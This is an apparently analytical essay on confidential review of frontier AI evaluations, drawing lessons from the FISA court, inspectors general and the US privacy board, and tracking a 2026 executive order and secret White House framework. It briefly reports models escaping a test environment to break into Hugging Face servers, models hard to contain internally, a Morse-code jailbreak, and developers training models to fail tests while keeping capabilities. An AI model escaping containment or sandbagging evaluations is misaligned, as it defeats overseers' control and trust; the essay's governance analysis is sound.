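# Closed Review Bodies for Confidential Frontier AI Evaluations: Lessons from the FISA Court, Inspectors General and the US Privacy Board

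## What a closed review of AI test results is

A closed review body examines secret material and decides or advises on it without public hearings. Governments have long used such bodies to supervise spying. They now matter to artificial intelligence because developers test their frontier models (those among the most generally capable at the time) for abilities that could cause serious harm, and some of the results are unsafe to publish.

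On 5 December 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models, and both had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported the next day, in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, that neither company will publish its methods. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. A bank deciding how fast to replace its encryption would want to know why, but the companies could hardly show the bank their reasons without also helping attackers.

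Companies usually compromise between disclosure and confidentiality by publishing a summary of their test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded companies' written safety policies, quotes Anthropic's promise to release key information about its evaluations without the sensitive details. The study gave Anthropic's policy 90 per cent for sharing results with stakeholders but 50 per cent for replication by third parties, because nothing in it required an outsider to repeat the tests. Readers of such a summary learn what the company concluded but, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, they rarely learn the exact conditions of the test or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. That paper proposes independent auditors who see the confidential material and publish only their conclusions. A closed review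 body works in the same way, in that the public does not see the evidence and relies on the judgment of someone who has seen it and has no stake in the answer.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, also lists chemical and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research and the ability to act autonomously. It separately treats a system's propensities, meaning how likely the system is to use its capabilities.

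In a hypothetical cyber test, testers build a copy of a small company's network, with five machines, and put a marked file on the fifth. They give the model a login on the first machine, ordinary hacking tools and a two-hour limit, and run the test twenty times. The model fetches the file in seven runs, so it scores 35 per cent.

With so few runs, that figure is rough, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 59 per cent. A score of zero is even harder to interpret. If the model's true chance of success is 5 per cent and the runs are independent, it will fail all twenty about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Yet an attacker who makes a hundred attempts will get in at least once with a probability above 99 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). Testers call this a false negative. A false positive is the opposite mistake, which could happen, for example, if somebody left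 the password in a readable file and the model needed no skill to reach the fifth machine.

False negatives can come from bad luck, but also from testers asking in the wrong way. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users wrote in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. The report concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators with deeper access and more time would produce fewer false negatives and false positives.

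So a reviewer who sees only the 35 per cent figure has seen very little of the evidence. Most of it is in the test record, which covers the design of the network, the prompts and tools, the transcripts of all twenty runs, and the testers' reasons for stopping where they did.

### Four grounds for secrecy

People may want to keep parts of that record secret for different reasons, and a review body needs to know which reason applies.

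The first is the risk of misuse. Transcripts of the seven successful runs could serve as instructions for a break-in, and if the model used an unknown flaw in real software, publishing them would show readers how to exploit it. Publishing the techniques that drew out the behaviour could also be dangerous. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, and Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters also learns how to get round them.

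Classification is a legal status that the government assigns to material. Only people with a security clearance may then read the material, whether or not it would help an attacker. Classification applies to AI testing when officials measure a model against a classified benchmark. According to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs officials to do this for cyber capabilities.

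Commercial confidentiality protects the developer, because even modest access to a model can give away trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers inferred a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The same executive order makes government access to models subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

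The fourth reason for confidentiality is to protect the test itself. If the design of the five-machine network leaks, a developer could train its next model to fail that task while keeping the underlying ability, which would make the model look safer than it is. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

These grounds differ in who can lift the secrecy and when. A hazardous result becomes less dangerous as defenders repair the weakness; Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the middle of 2027. A company can waive its commercial confidence at any time, but only the government can declassify a result. Protection of the test lasts until the testers retire the task, and it is the only ground that requires keeping material from the developer under review. A body that labels everything "sensitive"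 loses these distinctions and gives the company an easy way to pass off an embarrassing result as a hazardous one.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A later survey chapter, *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, treats these three steps as the usual way to break the relationship down. Bovens's definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" often means little more than good conduct, and a designer can check an institution against it.

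Bovens holds that transparency alone does not amount to accountability, because information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it. A published safety report that nobody has the standing to question would not meet his definition. The definition also requires the possibility of consequences, although some scholars think explanation and debate are enough. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose a failure and suggest a remedy, after which parliament presses the minister, who presses the agency.

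Secrecy affects the three parts differently. Explanation may improve, since a developer can show a cleared reviewer transcripts that it could never publish. Questioning suffers more, because few people take part, most of the specialists who might spot a flawed test are excluded, and the reviewers may depend on the developer for everything they know. Formal consequences such as a veto still work in secret, but bad publicity, which Bovens counts among the informal sanctions, disappears unless the reviewer can tell somebody.

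The reviewer is also an actor itself, answerable to a legislature or to the public. Even explaining its decisions to them is difficult, because its reasons may rest on material it cannot repeat. A closed body could question a developer very hard without anyone outside being able to tell.

### The surveillance bodies

American surveillance oversight is a useful comparison because several bodies review the same kind of secret material with very different powers. It is also unusually open to study, because the government has declassified many of the surveillance court's opinions and the other reviewers publish much of their work.

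Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, in 1978 to put judges between the executive branch and secret surveillance inside the United States. It acted partly in response to evidence that officials had watched people without warrants for their political views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In an ordinary case, the government must show probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The court's own account of its work describes a one-sided proceeding in which the judge hears only the government. The judge sees the application, including classified facts, and can demand more information, hold a hearing or appoint an amicus, a security-cleared outside lawyer or expert. Judges have the formal power to refuse an application,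 shorten the surveillance or attach conditions to it, though critics have long called the court a rubber stamp. From 2008 until June 2026, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect foreigners' communications under rules that the court approved each year, without its approving each target. If the court found the rules deficient, it had to order the government to fix them within 30 days or stop.

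An inspector general works inside an agency and audits it. Congress wanted to end the conflict of interest that arises when officials control the audits of their own programmes, according to Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The report counted 70 such offices in July 2026, including one at the National Security Agency. The U.S. Code gives inspectors general timely access to all records of their agency's programmes, unless another statute expressly limits it, and lets them subpoena documents from outside the agency. National security can override these powers. One exception, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows the Attorney General to stop the Justice Department's inspector general from pursuing an audit that touches intelligence matters. Inspectors general report to the head of the agency and to Congress, but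 they have no authority to compel an agency to act, as Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026) states. The closest they come to compelling action is an urgent report of a serious problem, which the agency head must pass to Congress unaltered within seven days.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five seats and sits within the executive branch but outside the agencies it reviews. Under its founding statute in the U.S. Code, it examines the government's counterterrorism measures and whether officials have balanced the need for each one against privacy and civil liberties. Its members may see relevant records from any executive agency, including classified ones, and may interview officials, but the statute gives them no right to information about covert action. To get documents from anyone outside the executive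 branch, the board must ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena (a process also described in PCLOB's *History and Mission*). The Attorney General has 30 days to comply or explain a refusal in writing. PCLOB advises and reports but cannot block a programme. It must tell Congress about any proposal that went ahead against its advice.

### Where the comparison is weak

Surveillance review exists to protect individuals' rights against the state. When the FISA court hears a surveillance request, the target is an identifiable person with an interest in the outcome, and the hearing is closed partly so that this person does not find out. A lawyer can still imagine what the target would argue and present that case. A review of a dangerous AI model has no such target. A careless approval might harm many people, perhaps millions, and an overly cautious refusal would deprive others of a useful product,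 but none of these people has a particular connection to the case. It is therefore much less clear whom an opposing advocate would represent.

AI reviewers also face a different kind of question from FISA judges. A FISA judge decides whether the facts meet a legal standard, which judges are trained to do. An AI reviewer has to decide whether a technical claim is true, for instance that a model cannot cross the five-machine network, and legal training is little help with that. But a reviewer with access to the model and enough time can run the test again, change the prompts and see whether the result holds, whereas nobody can rerun an informant's conversation. Surveillance bodies mostly had to check the government's paperwork, while an AI body with that access can choose to do more.

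Finally, the party under review is often a company. Inspectors general and PCLOB see agency files because Congress can order the agencies to open them, but both need a subpoena for private records. A company's records are private, so an AI reviewer must get access through a statute or the developer's consent. A developer that has only consented can withdraw, whereas a federal agency cannot opt out of review by its inspector general. But a company has customers, investors and insurers who may leave or charge more after a bad finding. This gives an AI reviewer a source of pressure that the surveillance bodies never had, provided it may tell those people something about what it found.

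## The classified US review of frontier models

The US government's current closed review grew out of a more open arrangement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. It published some of its findings, including reports in September 2025 and May 2026 on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

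On June 9, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the White House had reined in CAISI and told it to stop publishing its assessments. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the president's new executive order was giving another group work that CAISI already did.

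The report relied on unnamed sources, but CAISI's later output mostly fits it. In November the Associated Press found that the unit had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). At least one exception came in July, when CAISI and its British counterpart released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, cites that assessment in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, but complains that CAISI no longer publishes findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also asks why it reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

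Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, had objected earlier. In a letter to Cairncross on 26 June, he supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA) but asked that CAISI be free to publish as much as possible. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and alerts businesses to insecure Chinese models. His examples make the halt harder to defend on commercial grounds, because DeepSeek releases its models openly and CAISI does not need a company's trust to test them. Officials might still have wanted to protect CAISI's test methods or keep dangerous details private, but either aim could usually be met by cutting parts of a report.

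### Section 3 of the executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 allowed 60 days, until 1 August, to build a system for reviewing frontier models. It put three officials in charge: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of CAISI's parent institute, but Section 3 does not mention CAISI itself.

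Section 3(a) requires the officials to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no other definition of that term. On this wording, a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the benchmark.

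Section 3(a) then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with others. This most naturally means that the director sets the threshold and designates models by applying it. Budd read the same passage as letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, which the order allows "as appropriate". On either reading, the head of an intelligence agency makes the central decision.

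A developer may therefore learn that its model exceeds the threshold without learning why. Suppose the classified benchmark contained something like the five-machine network described earlier, and a tester had left a password in a readable file. The developer's engineers might spot the mistake in the transcripts within minutes. If officials withhold the transcripts, the false positive will stand unless somebody inside the government notices it. But the same secrecy also prevents the developer from training a model to fail the test on purpose.

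Section 3(b) tells officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will have early access.

A developer can give officials access to a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which comes before general release. If the partner release were planned for 1 October, officials could have access from 1 September, though a week's access would also satisfy the text. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protect both the developer and the country.

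Section 3 does not tell officials what to do with this access. It lists no tests beyond the cyber benchmark, sets no standard of acceptable risk, and does not require officials to write a finding or explain one to the developer. In Bovens's terms, the order lets officials question a developer, but its text omits the last step, consequences.

That omission is deliberate. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3 and doesn't affect any powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to force a halt to two of Anthropic's models.

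Section 5(c) states that the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Presidents routinely put this clause in executive orders, but it matters more here because the scheme has so few other rules. Without a claim under some other law, a developer could not sue officials for keeping its model too long, and a member of the public could not sue them for never examining it.

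### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The official explained that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in the *Complaint* (2026) by the non-profit Protect Democracy. On 4 August, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

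Those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Sources in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. Both accounts could be true if the draft differed from the final text.

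Some of the contents leaked, and Protect Democracy later collected the press reports in a court filing, the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). According to people with knowledge of the White House meetings, the framework covers closed-source models whose advanced capabilities could pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During a 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with a log of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have only restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model together.

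If the reports are right, the framework requires more of developers than the order did. The order mentions government access but not keeping a company's staff away from their own model, a restriction that could delay repairs as well as sales. Sharing the review among several offices may bring in more expertise, but it makes it harder to identify the official responsible for a mistake. The halt to CAISI's reports matters more because the framework excludes open models, and those reports were one of the few places where the public could read an official assessment of a downloadable model.

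### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy requested records from four federal bodies: Cairncross's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request documents from a federal agency. The group asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it. It asked for the same records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the repair of software flaws. It also asked the agencies for an index justifying anything they withheld (Protect Democracy, 2026).

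The group also asked for fast handling. Cairncross's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked the group to submit its request by another route. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not acknowledge the requests within ten days, according to Protect Democracy. On 1 September the group sued all four in the federal district court in Washington. It asked for an injunction requiring the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month.

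Protect Democracy argued that Congress could not oversee a programme whose terms it had not seen, and said, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." It added that companies left out of the scheme could not find out why, and that the public could not tell whether officials were choosing trusted partners on merit or as a favour. The group said it wanted only the procedures and terms built around the classified benchmarks and thresholds, not the benchmarks and thresholds themselves.

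The hurry had two main causes. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so the government might apply the rules to several more models before an ordinary lawsuit ended. GOLD EAGLE also depended on legal protections for companies that share cybersecurity information. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September, and Congress had to decide whether to renew them.

The group also pointed to a quicker disclosure. In July, models under internal testing at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. It had also invited the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research to investigate, and they published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts the same day. The case shows that a company and outside evaluators can publish a good deal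 about a serious security failure within weeks. It is weaker evidence about the framework, because a report on a past incident does not reveal how the government will test the next model.

In September the two sides appeared to make progress. The group narrowed its request in a joint status report on the 15th, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between them that month. But on 30 October Cairncross's office wrote, on behalf of all four defendants, that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. It claimed that every page was exempt. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of the letter and its index, and describes three groups of records.

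| Withheld records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority between Cairncross's office and the Office of Legal Counsel | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

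Exemption 1 protects national security, and the letter warns of "grave damage" from disclosure. Exemption 3 covers material that another statute keeps secret, and the government relies on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information. Exemption 4 protects business information that a company supplied in confidence. Exemption 5 protects privileged government communications, and the letter invokes the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

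The first claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified, because Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified material. Officials may have classified all or part of the framework since then, or the remark may have been wrong. If the whole text was already classified in August, the company staff at the White House briefing would have needed security clearances to read it. The deliberation privilege is also a poor fit for a finished document, because it protects advice that officials give before a decision. It fits the draft order of 24 May much better. The privilege for presidential communications might still cover the framework.

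The messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing companies for early access before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government withheld the messages because, it said, it had derived the list of partners from confidential customer lists that Cairncross's office had received for national security purposes. It seems that developers proposed their customers and officials approved them. The only record the government identified on legal authority is a draft written nine days before the president signed the order.

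Bot Mutiny notes that the letter does not reveal what the framework requires, which companies take part or which models it covers. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the public could read the rules but would not know whether officials had found or missed a fault in a model, because the group did not ask for the results of any review. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none was known by early December.

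### The arguments over secrecy

The administration has said little publicly to justify withholding the framework, but there is a reasonable case for some of the secrecy. A foreign government that obtained the benchmarks could learn which attacks American officials worry about and which they can detect. Thieves who obtained a list of trusted partners would know where to look for a powerful model before its general release, and some partners may guard it less well than the developer. Companies may also stop handing over customer lists if a competitor can obtain them with a FOIA request.

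Voluntary review has its own advantages. Trump's order presents the policy as cooperation with an industry he does not want to burden with regulation, and the vice president made a similar case in September, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Officials finished the framework in 60 days, whereas a law might have taken Congress years. Semafor reported that the framework was likely to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the companies had less reason to resist, because they had already accepted what the framework asked of them.

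These arguments support secrecy for the benchmarks and perhaps for the partners' names, but they are less convincing for a seven-page description of the procedure. An attacker might make use of a hospital's name, but would not be helped by knowing how many days a developer must wait for an answer. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Fortune, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the decision to keep the rules private "baffling". Fortune could not establish whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside criticism.

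In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Some critics distrust this administration in particular. On Protect Democracy's page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) accuses it of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests have weakened the administration's claim to be trusted with AI oversight. But the secrecy would still be a problem under a president these groups preferred, because nobody outside could check whether officials treated two developers alike.

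Secrecy also weakens the claim that the scheme is voluntary. Semafor pointed out that a company that missed the August briefing has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. A company that attended might worry about what officials could do to it under other laws if it refused, given that OpenAI limited a release in June at the government's request. Protect Democracy calls the result a "de facto regulatory regime". That may be too strong, because no developer is publicly known to have suffered for declining a review under the framework. But the list of participants is secret, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if one had.

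The White House announced more AI policy in the autumn but kept the framework closed. On 29 September Trump signed a second order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and the administration unveiled an accord with industry. That month he also asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had a budget of $10 million and no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

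### Models that developers keep for themselves

The order that created the framework has a gap that publishing the framework would not fix. Under section 3(b), government access begins up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to trusted partners. If the developer plans no release, access never begins. A company could use a very capable model for months to write software, run experiments or train its successor without the order providing for government access.

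The models that broke into Hugging Face's servers were still in internal testing at OpenAI, so a review timed to their release would have come too late. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

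A strict release review could even widen the gap by giving a developer another reason to keep its best model to itself. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask the government to assess models "under development". Anthropic and OpenAI also consulted officials about cryptographic weaknesses they found while testing unreleased models. In both cases, however, the developer decides whether to come forward. A review body could instead start the review period when a model first passes a set capability threshold, or when a developer first uses it internally. The body would then need a way to learn that this had happened, and the 2026 order gives officials no power to demand that information.

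## Deciding what is published and what stays secret

The White House kept its entire framework for reviewing frontier models secret, including the benchmarks and the procedure. The designer of a review body can instead decide separately whether to publish each kind of information a review produces, since some kinds may help an attacker while others would harm almost nobody.

This choice comes first because outsiders need some published information to judge the later choices. If review outcomes stay secret, for instance, the public cannot tell whether the reviewers' independence affects their decisions. Fair rules are also easier to agree on before the first bad result, while neither the developer nor the officials have anything embarrassing to protect.

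### Eight layers of a review

The table divides the review of one model into seven layers and adds an eighth for statistics covering many reviews. The last column gives a starting point, which a body could depart from if one of the four grounds for secrecy applied unusually strongly.

| Layer | Harm from publishing it | Loss from withholding it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the review | Reveals an unreleased product and may attract thieves | Nobody knows there is anything to ask about | Public by the model's release |
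| Legal basis | Almost none | Courts and legislators cannot tell whether the body exceeded its powers | Public in full |
| Trigger for review | Developers may stay just below it | Developers cannot plan, and outsiders cannot spot a model that escaped review | Public |
| Method (tasks, prompts, tools) | Gives attackers a recipe and lets developers train for the test | Outside experts cannot find mistakes in the test | Public outline, secret details |
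| Result | Points attackers to a capability or an unrepaired flaw | Customers and defenders cannot judge their exposure | Public category, number of runs and margin of error |
| Decision | Costs the developer sales, perhaps because of a false positive | Favouritism is invisible | Public at once |
| Reasons | May repeat secret facts | Nobody can check that the body treats similar cases alike | Redacted version by a fixed date |
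| Yearly statistics | May identify a developer if there are few cases | Patterns of delay or leniency stay hidden | Public |

These starting points are close to those of the AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy, who argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that classification should protect specific technical findings, but not the fact that a review happened, how long it took or how it ended.

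In the example of the five-machine network, the body could announce that it had tested the model for cyber capabilities under a named law. It could also say that the model completed a multi-step break-in in 7 of 20 attempts, each with a two-hour limit, and that the developer may release it only to vetted customers. Readers could work out from these figures how uncertain the result is. An attacker would learn that the model is worth stealing, but not the network's layout, the prompts or the flaws that the model exploited.

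The number of attempts matters most when the result is reassuring. If a review body publishes only the sentence "the model did not complete the task", readers cannot tell whether the model failed five times or five hundred. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 per cent, while five hundred are compatible with a rate of no more than about 0.6 per cent (both figures are the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval).

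Developers already publish some results as categories. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Defenders could prepare for such a model without seeing any evaluation transcripts. But OpenAI had both defined the category and placed its own model in it. A review body could at least take over deciding which models belong in the category.

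Publishing one layer can also reveal another. If the trigger covers only cyber capabilities, announcing that a model is restricted reveals what kind of result it had. Before each publication, the body would have to consider what readers could infer by combining it with earlier ones.

### What the surveillance system publishes

American law requires two of these layers, the reasons and the yearly statistics, to be published even for a court that sits in secret. Congress passed the rule on reasons in 2015, after the public learned that a secret legal interpretation had allowed the bulk collection of phone records. The current text, in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers every opinion in which the FISA court interprets the law in a significant way. The Director of National Intelligence must review each opinion for declassification and make it public "to the greatest extent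 practicable", though a redacted version is enough.

The Director can waive publication to protect national security or intelligence sources and methods. If so, the Attorney General must write a public summary of the court's legal interpretation and state that it is not part of the court's opinion. The public therefore still gets some account of how the court interpreted the law, though the government's chief lawyer writes it.

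When the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released an opinion from September 2024, it explained how it redacts (ODNI, 2025). It consults the intelligence agencies about which details could cause serious damage if published. It blacks out many descriptions of targets, techniques and technology but publishes the legal analysis. Its reviewers also check that nobody has used a redaction to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, or to spare someone embarrassment.

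A redacted opinion can be informative even when the central fact is missing. In January 2025 the court refused to let the government use a particular surveillance technique because the proposed use did not meet the statute's requirements. ODNI (2025) published the opinion that July with redactions. In the next case, ODNI (2025) disclosed exactly why the court had rejected part of a new programme against drug trafficking, and readers can follow the reasoning without knowing whom the agencies wanted to watch. The NSA and the CIA had proposed rules for handling and searching Americans' information. The statute requires that the information be necessary for an intelligence purpose, not merely related to one, and the proposed rules left out that stricter standard. The government changed the rules and the court approved them.

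An AI review body would have more trouble than a court does separating its reasons from its secrets. A judge's reasoning about a statute makes sense without the name of the target, but a finding that a model cannot break into a network rests on the tasks, the prompts and the transcripts. If the body redacted all of those, little reasoning would remain. It would do better to write two documents from the start, one public and one secret. The public one would cover the kind of task, the number of runs, the time allowed, the access the testers had and the main reason to doubt the result.

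The yearly statistics come in two reports. The first, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, gives the number of applications and certifications the government submitted and how many the court granted, modified or denied. It also names every amicus the court appointed and gives the number of times the court found that appointing one was not appropriate. Naming the amici lets outsiders look up their experience and possible conflicts of interest without learning anything about the surveillance.

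The second report comes from the intelligence agencies. The Director began releasing it voluntarily in 2014, and Congress later required many of its figures. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the thirteenth in the series, gives the estimated number of foreign targets under Section 702 and the number of search terms that agencies used to look for Americans' communications.

Such totals are easy to misread. In 2025, the NSA revealed 24,487 Americans' identities to other agencies that asked for them, up from 12,873 the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to a single intelligence report about foreign hackers who were trying to break into critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, the increase would look like a sharp change in policy. ODNI also counts each renewal of a court order as a new order but does not count amendments, so the number of orders is not the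 number of people under surveillance.

Small numbers create a different problem because they can reveal individual cases. Until June 2025 the executive branch treated the number of Section 702 certifications submitted in 2024 as classified, and the courts' report redacted it. An AI review body's numbers would also be small, since few companies build frontier models. If it reported that it had reviewed six models and delayed one by four weeks, readers could probably identify the delayed model from the release dates. This risk is a weak reason for secrecy if the body has already announced the decision, as the table suggests, but a better reason not to publish a breakdown of unreleased models by type of danger.

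### How long publication takes

In 2024 Congress gave the Director 180 days to finish each declassification review. The next table shows the time between each court decision and its publication. Most of the exact dates come from Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report* and from ODNI's own releases.

| Date of opinion | What the court did | Date of publication | Days |
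|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Approved revised Section 702 rules | 2 May 2025 | 214 to 243 |
| 28 January 2025 | Refused the use of a surveillance technique | 11 July 2025 | 164 |
| 20 February 2025 | Rejected some rules of the drug-trafficking programme | 19 August 2025 | 180 |
| 18 March 2025 | Approved the yearly renewal of Section 702 surveillance | 12 September 2025 | 178 |
| 9 April 2025 | Approved the corrected drug-trafficking rules | 19 August 2025 | 132 |
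| 17 March 2026 | Approved the next yearly renewal | Still secret on 24 November 2026 | More than 250 |

Two of the five published opinions came out within two days of the 180-day mark, which suggests that officials use most of the time they are given. That wait would be far too long for AI, because customers may have replaced the model by the time the explanation appears. A body that wrote its public and secret documents at the same time could reasonably aim for 30 days.

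Congress receives significant opinions sooner than the public does. The Justice Department must send the relevant committees a classified copy within 45 days, and ODNI (2025) noted that it had also given the March 2025 opinion to PCLOB, the privacy board. An AI body could likewise give a legislative committee the full record within weeks, while the public version is being redacted.

The March 2026 opinion shows how the arrangement can fail. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the judge found serious problems with the filtering tools that agencies use to search for Americans' messages. The Justice Department delivered the classified version to Congress in April. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, then asked for the opinion to be published within 15 days so that the Senate could use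 it in its debate on renewing Section 702. Their letter appears in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden).

The administration did not publish it. On 3 June Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, told his colleagues that they and their cleared staff could read his classified letter about the court's findings in a secure office before voting. Senators could not repeat the findings to voters or ask an outside expert about them.

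Baratta put the deadline for publication at 13 September, 180 days after the court issued the opinion. But the statute counts from the start of the declassification review and does not say when the review must start. This loophole cannot explain the whole delay. The two committee leaders wrote around the end of April that the review was already under way, so the 180 days ran out in late October at the latest. VPNLab's *Senators* (2026) reports that Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff asked the administration to name the officials responsible for the delay. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct.

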